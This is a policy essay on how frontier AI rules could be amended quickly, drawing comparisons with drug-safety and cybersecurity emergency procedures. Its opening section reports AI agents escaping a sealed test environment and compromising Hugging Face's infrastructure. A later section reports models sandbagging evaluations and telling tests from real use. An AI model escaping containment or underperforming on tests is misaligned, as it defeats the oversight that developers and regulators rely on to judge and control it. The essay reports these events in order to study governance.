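# Emergency amendment of frontier AI rules: procedures, triggers and safeguards

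## What an emergency amendment is

An emergency amendment is a change to a binding rule of general application that a legislature or agency makes by a faster procedure than usual because delay would be dangerous. Drug regulators, cybersecurity agencies and financial supervisors can all change binding duties within weeks or less. AI rules may need emergency amendment because a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) could turn out to have a dangerous ability that the rules do not mention, or cause a kind of accident that their drafters did not foresee.

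Both things happened in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. Results on cyber tests jumped that year. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, that releasing a similarly capable model to the public without warning would probably not have broken any law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that companies' voluntary frameworks had not anticipated the threshold Mythos crossed either. That summer, according to the legal research institute LawAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious containment failures within a few weeks. In one case, in July, OpenAI's agents, which are models that act on their own over many steps, escaped their sealed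 test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### What the rules cover

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues gave an early definition of frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. They chose "could" because many precautions must be taken before anyone knows what a model can do. They also conceded that the definition was too imprecise for a statute.

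Legislators have mostly relied on the amount of computation used in training to decide which models their rules cover. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53 (2025), and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", and it lets the European Commission designate other models directly. The main advantage of a computation threshold is that developers can estimate the figure before training starts. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Computation also becomes a less reliable proxy for capability as algorithms improve.

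California's 2024 bill SB 1047 shows how quickly a numerical threshold can become outdated. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the governor's veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind R1, a leading system at the time. The bill would have let an agency revise its computation threshold from 2027, but only a new statute could have changed the cost threshold.

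Developers above the threshold have fairly standard duties. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills and the EU's Code of Practice, and found that all of them require developers to keep a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks found. Nearly all also require developers to secure the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that a thief would need to run a copy. Many require developers to report critical safety incidents, though the definition varies between laws. California allows 15 days for a report, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury, while New York allows 72 hours.

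The rules are thinnest on limits to release. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York has kept that provision. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Each company therefore sets out its precautions in its own framework, which it may rewrite if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Because the law contains so few limits that an emergency amendment could tighten, lawmakers would first have to add a substantive duty, which is a larger step than changing a number.

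### Halt, order and amendment

Suppose a developer called Alder releases a model for office work and programming. Two months later, a university team finds that the model, with a common add-on tool, can take over the control equipment of water-treatment plants without expert help. The rules in force require tests for weapons design and for attacks on office networks, but nobody thought to list industrial equipment. One workable safeguard would be for Alder to check the identity of anyone who asks for work on such equipment and refuse those it cannot verify.

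An automatic halt is a suspension that takes effect under a rule written in advance, when a measured value reaches a set level. For example, a rule might require any model that scores above a certain mark on a named test to go offline until its developer fixes the problem. No official has to make a decision when that happens, but the drafters have to choose the test beforehand, and in this case they didn't choose one for industrial equipment. Alder's model would go offline only if its new ability happened to push its score above the mark on a test they did choose.

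An emergency order is a binding command to a named company or about a named product. For example, an official who finds that Alder's model is dangerous can order Alder to add the identity check, or to withdraw the model until it has done so. She can act within hours, and Alder can argue its case and appeal. The order does not apply to Birch, a competitor whose next model has the same ability.

An emergency amendment changes the text of the rule. From a stated date, every developer of a frontier model with this ability must check identities, and must test for the ability before release. These duties apply to Birch and to companies that do not exist yet, although none of them has done anything wrong.

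Unlike an order, an amendment gives new duties to developers that nobody named. An agency that sends the same order to each of five developers gets close to an amendment in practice, but a sixth developer has no new duty. If-then rules, which Winter and Bullock recommend, impose duties that apply only once a stated condition occurs. They can resemble amendments because they can bind every developer at once, but they don't change the text. They therefore belong with the automatic halt and share its weakness, which is that the drafters must have foreseen the condition.

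Current proposals rely heavily on orders to individual developers. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for US federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require every developer's framework to contain conditions for stopping development or deployment. Senior officials could order a halt, a specific safeguard or a recall, and the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Minimum standards for all developers would change only on a fixed review cycle. If a danger arose that the standards did not cover, the government would issue an order to a company and leave the standards unchanged until the next review. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would grant a similar power. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could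 suspend or restrict one developer's model for 45 days on a preliminary determination and for 90 days on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Such orders may be enough when the fault lies in one product. If a dangerous ability comes from a technique that every leading developer uses, officials will have to issue the same order to other developers within weeks.

### From signal to expiry

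A fast revision starts with a signal, which is information suggesting a new or changed risk that nobody has yet confirmed. An assessment then establishes whether the risk is real and how large it is. If the result meets a condition set in law, called the trigger, the fast procedure may or must begin. Officials choose a legal instrument and decide how long it will last. They later review it, and it either expires or is replaced by a permanent rule. The process can fail at any of these steps.

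Signals often have to come from the people with the least reason to send them. Developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed on internal tests, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that much of this information stays undisclosed. A signal may be a capability finding (evidence from testing or use that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not harm has occurred) or a near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not). Reporting duties are better at catching harm that has already happened. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act count the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if death or bodily injury results, so a company that discovers a theft before anyone is hurt need not report it under that heading. Employees could report some of what companies do not,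 but SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only staff whose job includes dealing with catastrophic risk.

Assessments can overstate or understate a model's capabilities. Models sometimes reach correct answers on a test through shortcuts, which inflates their scores. They can also underperform during testing, known as sandbagging, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. An assessment may also be too narrow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends fresh modelling of every existing capability that a newly discovered risk domain is likely to affect. It also quotes a company's plan to widen monitoring in response to near misses, inside the company or elsewhere in the industry.

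The trigger is hard to draft because precise wording can miss whatever its drafters did not foresee, but vague wording leaves the decision to whoever holds office. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for scoring policies, favours precision. It gives its highest mark for updating to policies with review triggers tied to specific technological advances. SB 53 has no such trigger for changing its definitions. Instead, from January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review them each year and send its recommendations to the Legislature.

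Officials may then have no legal tool available, or only a slow one. In the United States, an agency that wants to change a regulation ordinarily publishes a proposal, takes comments and answers them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* says this takes several months to several years. Under the good cause exception, an agency may skip these steps when they are "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Agencies have occasionally taken similar shortcuts for AI. In October 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security waived the usual 30-day wait for an interim rule against selling certain advanced chips to China. The European Union took about eight months in 2025–26 to amend its AI Act.

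Duration is hard to get right. Seventy-two hours is long enough to stop a release but far too short to write a general rule, while a measure with no end date may stay in force indefinitely. A sunset, the date on which a measure lapses unless the authorities adopt it again, forces them to reconsider. Renewal can still become a formality, particularly if the officials who issued the measure also review it, or if nobody has collected evidence on whether it worked. The FRONTIER Act would allow renewal of a final order only on a new finding. A sunset can also arrive too early, while the danger persists and the permanent rule is still in draft.

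### The case for speed and the case against it

One argument for amending rules quickly is that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker showing a median gap of 49 days between a leading lab's frontier releases in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. At that rate, a year-long rulemaking spans about seven releases. Some harms are also impossible to reverse, since a developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues asked for standards that could go through "rapid iteration", because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and models can spread quickly. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, want mechanisms that can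 adjust a metric's value and also replace the metric when it stops working.

Consultation takes time, but it helps officials find errors. When the Biden administration proposed that developers report safety-test results and security measures to the government, OpenAI and Anthropic did not object to the idea, but they suggested changes to the nature and frequency of the reports and stressed the need to handle the information securely. Companies may understand such details better than the officials drafting a rule, and an agency acting under the good cause exception may learn of them only after the rule is in force. Public comment also makes unelected officials accountable for their choices.

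Firms need stable rules as well. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider whether developers can tell, before they start training a model, that the law will apply. A threshold that changed suddenly during a training run would defeat that purpose.

Winter and Bullock support the objection to rules made in alarm with history, arguing that attempts to regulate poorly understood risks have often produced ineffective or counterproductive law that is hard to change once in place. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. They want governments to gather information and build expertise now, and to hold off on restrictive rules until the need is clear. But they also think that hiring experts and designing lawful powers takes years and cannot wait for the emergency. Bullock (2026)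 grants the libertarian worry that a government with new powers may look for reasons to use them, and says he cannot promise that no one will abuse them.

The case for acting fast is stronger where a danger spreads irreversibly, as when a model's weights leak, because a legislature can later repeal a bad rule. This holds only to the extent that repeal really happens, and the stickiness that Winter and Bullock describe suggests that it often does not. The objections also apply more strongly to amendments than to orders, because a mistaken amendment burdens every developer, while a mistaken order disrupts one company's business for some weeks. For a danger seen in a single product, it seems sensible to begin with an order and amend the rule once there is evidence that other models share the problem.

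### When loosening is urgent

Alder's identity check might lock out the engineers who use the model to find and repair flaws in water plants. The plants would remain exposed while the rule stood, so waiting a year for the ordinary procedure would cause the very kind of harm the amendment was meant to prevent.

Something similar happened with US export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s. The rules defined a supercomputer by how many theoretical operations it could perform per second. Commercial machines soon reached that threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid damaging the American computer industry. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* judges that the controls were ineffective at best for several years.

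By contrast, ARI's blueprint never lets standards fall below a level already set, and the regulator may add new categories of risk but not remove those in the statute. Technical requirements may relax as safety research advances, provided that the public's margin of safety does not shrink. These limits are meant to stop developers from backsliding, which is a reasonable aim for standards set after careful review. They would suit an emergency amendment badly, because a level set in haste and without consultation is the most likely to need lowering. But if rules could be loosened quickly, developers could present any costly duty as an emergency. An official who wants to relax a rule quickly should therefore have to produce evidence that delay would cause serious harm, just as she would to tighten it.

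## Drug safety: from a suspected side effect to a changed licence

Drug regulators routinely change the conditions on products that people are already using, because a clinical trial typically enrols a few thousand people and so misses rare harms. A trial of 3,000 has only about a one-in-four chance of including anyone who suffers a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000. Regulators therefore license a drug on incomplete evidence, collect reports once doctors start prescribing it, and change the licence if those reports reveal a problem. A licence covers a named company's product, so most of these changes resemble an emergency order more than an emergency amendment.

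### From the clinic to the database

Suppose a doctor in Lyon treats a woman for acute liver injury a month after she began taking a new arthritis drug. The doctor doesn't know whether the drug caused the injury, but suspicion is enough to report it to the French regulator or the manufacturer. A company that learns of a serious suspected reaction has 15 days to enter it in EudraVigilance, a database that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs.

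EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) records nearly 1.8 million reports that year. Companies met the 15-day deadline for about 97% of their serious reports, and national regulators for 86%. The same case may be reported more than once, for instance by both the patient and her doctor, so staff checked about 203,000 pairs of possible duplicates.

Software then produces a screening report for each active substance, listing the reactions reported with it. EMA and the national regulators generated 14,555 of these reports in 2025, just over half on a monthly cycle and the rest every three or six months. Weeks could therefore pass before anyone looks at the Lyon case alongside similar ones.

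### The reporting odds ratio

The screening looks for disproportionality, meaning that a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all the others. Suppose that the database holds 100,000 reports, 1,000 of them about the arthritis drug:

| | Liver injury | Any other reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Arthritis drug | a = 12 | b = 988 |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 98,800 |

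Liver injury accounts for 1.2% of the reports about the arthritis drug and 0.2% of the rest. The reporting odds ratio compares the odds in the two rows:

ROR = (a/b) ÷ (c/d) = ad/bc = (12 × 98,800) ÷ (988 × 200) = 6.0

Twelve reports are not many, and chance could have produced a few of them. The 95% confidence interval gives a range for the ratio that allows for this:

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

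The square root is 0.299, and the interval runs from about 3.3 to 10.8. It is wide almost entirely because a is small. The term 1/12 makes up 93% of the sum under the root.

The guide *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* gives the usual threshold for a statistical signal as a lower bound above 1 and at least three reports (five in some versions). The arthritis drug easily meets this threshold. With the other three numbers unchanged, five reports of liver injury would have been just enough to meet it.

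EMA tested the same threshold on a similar statistic, the proportional reporting ratio, which divides one percentage by the other and is 5.9 here. According to PharmTech, a trade magazine, the screening could have found safety problems earlier than routine methods in about 54% of the cases that proved important.

But a ratio of 6 does not mean that the drug multiplies the risk of liver injury by six. The table counts reports and does not show how many people took the drug. Twelve cases among 10,000 patients would be alarming, while twelve among ten million might be fewer than would occur without the drug, yet the ratio would be 6.0 either way. Doctors also report more readily when a drug is new or in the news. And people with arthritis often take other medicines that can damage the liver, so many of the patients who took the drug may already have been at risk.

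The ratio can also hide a real problem. If a mass vaccination campaign adds 100,000 reports to the database, 2,000 of which mention liver injury, c rises to 2,200 and d to 196,800. The arthritis drug's ratio then falls to about 1.1, although the risk to people taking it hasn't changed. Statisticians call this masking, and EMA's specialists have studied how far reports about COVID-19 vaccines caused it.

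### From a statistic to a committee

Because the number is such weak evidence, it only prompts a review of the reports. A reviewer checks whether the injury began after the treatment did, whether it eased when the patient stopped treatment, whether another illness or drug explains it, and whether the label already warns of it. EMA reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025 and closed 894 of them at this stage. Only 33 had reached the next stage by the end of the year, and national regulators contributed another 27.

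Monitoring by drug companies added almost nothing. Under a pilot scheme that ran from 2018 to 2025, manufacturers monitored the database for selected substances and notified regulators of what they found. They sent 61 of these notices in nearly eight years, and regulators confirmed one. Requiring AI developers to report their own models' dangers may also reveal little unless someone else is looking for those dangers too.

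The 60 confirmed signals went to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), a standing body that includes experts from every member state and representatives of doctors and patients. It meets for four days roughly every month, and the agenda for its July meeting (EMA, 2026) lists urgent procedures straight after the introductory items.

By the end of 2025 the committee had recommended new product information for 26 of the 60 signals, or 43%. It considered routine monitoring sufficient for 12 and was still assessing 21. The remaining signal led to a formal review of a licence. Of the 39 signals the committee had finished assessing, 27 led to action. This share is high because reviewers had already discarded many weak signals. The new information ranged from a warning about eyelash growth with a cancer drug to revised precautions for clozapine, an antipsychotic that can destroy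 white blood cells.

The formal review examined a live vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, after elderly recipients had to go to hospital. In May 2025 EMA quickly advised against giving it to people aged 65 and over while the committee investigated. In July, with better evidence, EMA replaced that restriction with looser advice to vaccinate only people at significant risk of infection.

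### Fast routes in the European Union

The quickest change can come from the manufacturer. Under the EU's regulation on licence variations, a company that sees a risk to public health may impose an urgent safety restriction on its own product, for example by telling doctors not to give the arthritis drug to anyone with liver disease. It must inform the regulator at once. If the regulator doesn't object within 24 hours, the restriction counts as accepted, and the company then has 15 days to apply for a formal change to the licence. This relies on the company choosing to act, though lawsuits over liver injuries would give it good reason to.

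A national government can also act alone. *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), the EU's code on medicines, lets a member state suspend a drug's licence and prohibit its use on its territory where public health requires urgent action. The state must give its reasons to the Commission, EMA and the other member states by the next working day. The suspension has no fixed end date and lasts until a definitive decision is made.

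That decision comes through the urgent Union procedure in Article 107i of the same directive. A member state or the Commission must start the procedure when safety data lead it to consider suspending or revoking a licence, banning supply or refusing a renewal, or when it learns that a company has withdrawn a drug over safety concerns. For milder steps, such as lowering the recommended dose, the procedure applies only if someone considers urgent action necessary. The procedure therefore depends on an official's judgement, and no reporting odds ratio triggers it automatically.

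EMA announces the case and invites evidence from companies, doctors and the public. PRAC then has 60 days to make a recommendation, which must include any dissenting views. If it recommends a new warning, it must propose the wording. A second body then has 30 days to respond. This is EMA's main medicines committee if any of the drugs has an EU-wide licence, and a group of national regulators otherwise. It may disagree with PRAC but must explain the scientific grounds. PRAC and the second body can shorten their deadlines, and the Commission can take or request temporary measures at any point. If the case involves an EU-wide licence, the Commission makes the final decision.

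EMA must also check whether the concern extends to other drugs of the same type and, if it does, widen the case to include them. This partly solves the problem of Birch, the competitor that an order to Alder would not reach, because a regulator with the same duty would have had to look for Birch. But the resulting decision binds only products that already have licences, so a company that applies next year has no new duty under it.

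Changing medicines law takes far longer than changing a licence. In November 2026 the European Parliament approved a reform of EU medicines law that legislators had been debating since 2023. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), most of the reform will apply only from December 2028. Drug regulators move quickly because the law already gives them broad powers over each licence and they seldom need a change in the law.

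### Fast routes in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once had to negotiate most safety warnings with drug makers. The agency later said that these talks were often protracted and that it had few tools to end them. It took more than a year to agree on a heart-risk warning with the maker of Vioxx, a painkiller that the company later withdrew. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order changes to warnings, under section 505(o)(4) of the main drug statute.

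The FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025), a draft guide for companies, sets out the steps for changing a drug's label. The agency writes to the manufacturer, describes the new safety information and usually proposes wording. The company has 30 days to submit a revised label or explain why none is needed. If the company accepts the FDA's wording unchanged, it can often start using the new label as soon as the agency receives the submission. If the two sides disagree, they have 30 days for discussion, which the FDA may extend. The agency then has 15 days to issue an order, and the company must comply within 15 days or appeal within five.

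A company that contests every point can delay for about 90 days, not counting any extension or appeal. The time limits for the two European committees also add up to about 90 days. Fines for disobeying an order are capped at $1 million per proceeding, which a large manufacturer could easily afford, but disobeying also makes it illegal to ship the drug.

The FDA expects such orders to be rare, because the possibility of one encourages companies to agree. A 2019 notice in the Federal Register estimated that 351 companies a year would post new labels under this procedure and that 36 would object.

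When several companies sell drugs with the same problem, the FDA intends to write to all of them on the same day and set a common end date for the discussions. One company's refusal doesn't delay the others. This comes close to amending a rule. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the trade group PhRMA complained that a company might have to adopt wording its competitors had drafted. It also objected that the agency had given itself 45 days to act on acceptable labels, up from 30, without explaining why.

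The health secretary has a much stronger power when a drug poses an "imminent hazard to the public health", and can suspend its approval immediately and offer the company an expedited hearing afterwards. The statute forbids the secretary to delegate this decision. The standard example is the 1977 suspension of phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. Phenformin also let some patients postpone insulin and follow a less restrictive diet, and the plaintiffs in *Forsham v. Califano* asked a federal court to block the suspension, but the court let it stand.

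Under US federal regulations (eCFR), suspending a brand-name drug in this way also suspends its generic copies. Officials have hardly used the power since phenformin. Most companies withdraw a dangerous drug when the FDA asks, and requiring a cabinet member to decide personally probably discourages officials from using the power in less clear cases.

### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause

The best-known fast decision of recent years used none of these powers. On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing US use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. They had six reports of a rare blood clot in the brain with a low platelet count, all in women aged 18 to 48, one of whom had died. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses, so the agencies acted on fewer than one reported case per million doses.

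Six cases were enough because this combination is extremely unusual, and because European regulators had just linked a similar condition to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses related technology. Another reason for the pause was to give the agencies time to warn doctors that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could make this condition worse.

The recommendation was not binding, but states and pharmacy chains stopped giving the vaccine within hours. The CDC's outside advisers met the next day and decided they needed more data. By the advisers' second meeting, on 23 April, the agencies had confirmed 15 cases among nearly 8 million doses. The rate was about seven per million among women under 50 and below one per million among older women. The advisers voted to resume, and the agencies lifted the ten-day pause that evening, adding a new warning to the vaccine's fact sheets. In May 2022, after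 60 confirmed cases and nine deaths, the FDA restricted the vaccine to adults who could not or would not take a different one.

The pause damaged confidence in this vaccine. In YouGov's polling, the share of Americans who considered it safe fell from 52% just before the announcement to 37% just after, while opinion of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines barely moved. It is less clear whether the pause made people less willing to be vaccinated at all. Daily vaccinations in the United States peaked that week and then declined, but many of the people keenest to be vaccinated had already had a dose by then, so the timing alone can't show that the pause caused the decline. The polls also don't show what would have happened to trust if the agencies had stayed silent and the cases had come out later.

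### What carries over to AI

Drug regulators match the strength of their action to the strength of the evidence. A reviewer looks into a high ratio, a committee considers a plausible set of cases, and a licence usually changes only after that committee has weighed the harm against the benefit. If the danger looks serious, regulators use temporary measures in the meantime. An AI regulator could treat the university team's discovery about Alder's model in the same way. The first report would oblige someone to repeat the test, and if the repeat confirmed the finding, that would justify a temporary order to Alder and a check on Birch.

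Confirming a suspected danger could be faster with AI than with drugs. Nobody can give the woman in Lyon the arthritis drug again just to see whether her liver fails, but a second team can run the same attack on a copy of the water-plant controls within days. If the attack works again, that is stronger evidence than a dozen ambiguous reports.

A standing expert committee would also help because its members, rules of procedure and conflict-of-interest checks would be in place before an emergency. It would need to meet more often than PRAC. Ninety days is tolerable for a drug that stays the same from year to year, but nearly twice the typical gap between a leading AI lab's releases.

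Drug-safety statistics work poorly for AI. The reporting odds ratio needs thousands of reports that describe events in the same standard terms, and reports of serious AI incidents are too few and too varied. Regulators could judge the Johnson & Johnson cases because they knew how many doses people had received. A developer can count its accounts, but one account may run a thousand agents, and nobody can count the copies of a model whose weights are public. The number of users may also be the wrong denominator, because one person with Alder's model could cut off a whole city's water.

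Publicity also carries different risks for drugs and AI models. EMA announces an urgent procedure on its website so that doctors and patients can send in what they know, and the announcement doesn't make the drug more dangerous. But if a public notice said that Alder's model can take over water-treatment plants, attackers would learn which model to use.

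## Cybersecurity: emergency directives and lists that update a standing duty

A warning about a software flaw reaches attackers as well as defenders. When a company releases a patch, a corrected version of its code, attackers can compare it with the old version, find the flaw and look for machines that haven't been updated. The US government therefore often gives its own departments only days to make repairs. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can order them to deal with a single emergency. It can also add a flaw to a public list, and departments have a standing duty to fix everything on it.

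### Emergency directives

Section 3553(h) of title 44 of the U.S. Code gives the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to issue emergency directives, which CISA exercises in practice. The Secretary may use it only when a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or incident poses a substantial threat to an agency's information security. The Secretary may then direct the head of that agency to take any lawful action on its computer systems, including those a contractor runs for it. Military, intelligence and other national security systems are exempt.

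Each directive must state its reasons and duration. It must use the least intrusive means and last for the shortest practicable period, though the law sets no maximum. The Secretary must immediately notify the affected agencies and the White House budget office, which oversees their cybersecurity, and must report to Congress every year. Much of the deliberation happens in advance, because the department must write procedures that set thresholds for using the power and protect privacy.

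If even a directive would be too slow, the Secretary may use the department's own tools to detect and block intrusions on another agency's network. Only the Secretary can make that decision, much as only the health secretary can suspend a drug as an imminent hazard. The Secretary must notify Congress within seven days.

CISA can issue an emergency directive before an agency is attacked. In October 2025 it issued one about F5, a maker of networking equipment. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, quotes CISA's reasons in its notice *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025): hackers linked to a foreign government had stolen some of F5's source code and information about its vulnerabilities, which could give them a technical advantage.

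### Two days in February 2026

On 25 February 2026, CISA issued Emergency Directive 26-03 on Cisco's SD-WAN products, which manage the connections between an organisation's sites. Attackers were already exploiting one flaw that could let an outsider take administrative control without logging in. The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws*.

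That evening FedRAMP emailed every cloud provider in its marketplace. The email, *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026), said this was a real emergency and not a test. Providers had until 5 p.m. on Friday to act and report. FedRAMP collected the answers centrally so agencies would not each have to question the same companies.

A CISA directive gave agencies until 11:59 p.m. on Thursday to find their affected Cisco systems and send CISA a first inventory, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Calls on Agencies to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* (2026). They had until 5 p.m. on Friday to install Cisco's updates for two vulnerabilities. They also had to collect forensic evidence and investigate possible break-ins, because a patch does not remove an attacker who is already inside.

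Two weeks later, on 11 March, an update from CISA (2026) required further actions and another report. CISA could therefore begin with the most urgent steps and add to them later.

The inventory came first because an agency cannot patch equipment it has lost track of. Ampyx Cyber's *Would a CISA OT Directive Regulate Utilities?*, an article by the consultant Patrick Miller, cites a September 2026 federal audit which found that only seven of 22 civilian agencies had fully met the requirements for listing networked devices such as building controls and laboratory equipment.

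CISA has been slower to close directives than to issue them. In January 2026 it closed ten at once, the oldest from 2019. According to The Mainstream's *CISA closes 10 emergency cyber directives after security review* (2026), agencies had either completed the required actions or now had to take them under a standing directive. Agencies had probably finished much of the work years earlier, but the oldest directive stayed open for at least six years, even though the law intended such measures to be brief.

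### A list that creates new duties

An emergency directive is a large-scale emergency order that reaches about a hundred agencies but usually concerns one product or threat. In November 2021 CISA adopted a second design in Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 22-01, which told civilian agencies to fix everything in a public catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities. *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive Aimed at Reducing the Significant Risk* (2021), by the law firm Clark Hill, describes this as an alternative to issuing a separate emergency directive for each flaw. When CISA adds an entry to the catalogue, every agency that runs the affected software has a new duty, although the directive's text stays the same.

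Under CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a flaw could enter the catalogue only if it had a number in the standard public register of vulnerabilities, there was reliable evidence that attackers were exploiting it, and it had a clear remedy, such as a manufacturer's patch. Agencies normally had two weeks to fix a flaw, or six months if its number dated from before 2021. CISA could set a shorter deadline when the risk was grave. By early December 2026 the catalogue held 1,814 entries with deadlines, according to 0dayNews' unofficial tracker, *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*.

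Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, show how CISA adds an entry. They caused worldwide alarm on 20 October 2026 because they could let a stranger run code on any web server that used PHP. The next day CISA urged all organisations to patch immediately, though it had not yet seen anyone exploit the flaws, as gHale (2026) reported in *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now*. This was only advice, but on the evening of Monday 26 October CISA added both flaws to the catalogue, which gave civilian agencies until Thursday to fix them.

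The duty came five days after the advice because the catalogue requires evidence of exploitation, however dangerous a flaw looks. CISA counts even failed attempts as exploitation. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reports that the agency would not describe what it had seen. Two security companies had also retracted their recent claims of successful attacks, so outsiders could not easily check CISA's judgement. To bind agencies sooner, CISA could have considered an emergency directive, which requires only a reasonable suspicion.

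### The 2026 replacement

In June 2026 CISA replaced BOD 22-01 with BOD 26-04, which keeps the catalogue but no longer treats every entry as equally urgent. CISA (2026) cited attackers' use of AI as one reason. The deadline now depends on whether the machine is exposed to the public internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether they would gain total or partial control. Agencies judge the exposure of their own machines, but CISA publishes the other three answers for every numbered flaw, so it can change an agency's deadline by changing an answer (CISA, *BOD 26-04*, 2026).

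An agency must fix a flaw that meets all four criteria within three days and check whether anyone has already used it to break in. At one large agency that CISA studied, 1% of vulnerabilities fell under this deadline and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The directive therefore loosened many duties to tighten a few, which is sensible because the same staff have to make both the urgent and the routine fixes.

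Agencies must meet the new timelines by 7 December 2026, and some specialists doubt they can. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The law firm Wiley Rein calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). The firm also notes that the guidance does not cover flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or flaws that have no patch.

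### Whether agencies comply

It is hard to tell how much the catalogue has sped up repairs. CISA officials cite a finding by the telecoms company Verizon that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of catalogued vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time for a full repair rose to 43 days. These figures show that many organisations leave dangerous flaws open even after the government lists them. But they cover organisations in general, and the catalogue binds only federal agencies, so they don't show how quickly agencies acted.

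A binding duty may not be enough either. BOD 22-01 made agencies report their progress but did not penalise them for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Miller describes an audit of a different directive, on the secure configuration of cloud services. When the deadline passed in June 2025, 88 of 102 agencies had not adopted all the mandatory settings, and 78 still had not done so the following February. The auditors wrote that such directives have "no enforcement mechanism". CISA can only help agencies, report on them and refer the matter to the White House budget office. Agencies may do better with the catalogue, because installing a patch may be quicker than reconfiguring cloud services, but a short deadline is still poor evidence that they will make the fix quickly.

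### The pipeline directives

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) can issue similar commands to private companies. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to halt a major supply of fuel to the eastern United States. Three weeks later TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01* (2021) took effect for one year. It required operators to report cyber incidents and appoint a coordinator if TSA had notified them that their pipelines or gas facilities were critical. In July a second directive ordered specific protective measures.

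TSA did not have to consult the public on either. If its head determines that transport security requires a directive immediately, the statute requires TSA to issue it without notice or comment. The directive can last no more than 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board, a group of senior officials from several departments, ratifies it. The board ratified the July directive on 17 August, according to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive*. Such a board may catch a careless measure, but it is a weaker check on a politically motivated one, because its members serve the same president as the head of TSA.

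Operators soon complained that the July directive was unworkable. It prescribed detailed steps for things like passwords and patching. Some of these steps suited office computers better than pipeline controls, which may be decades old and cannot easily be stopped for an update. Ordinary consultation would probably have exposed the problem. Railway companies were about to receive their own directives, and their trade association told a House committee in November 2021 that TSA had not answered a detailed proposal from the industry, according to Progressive Railroading's *TSA’s new rail-cybersecurity directives are unnecessary, AAR’s Farmer tells Congress*.

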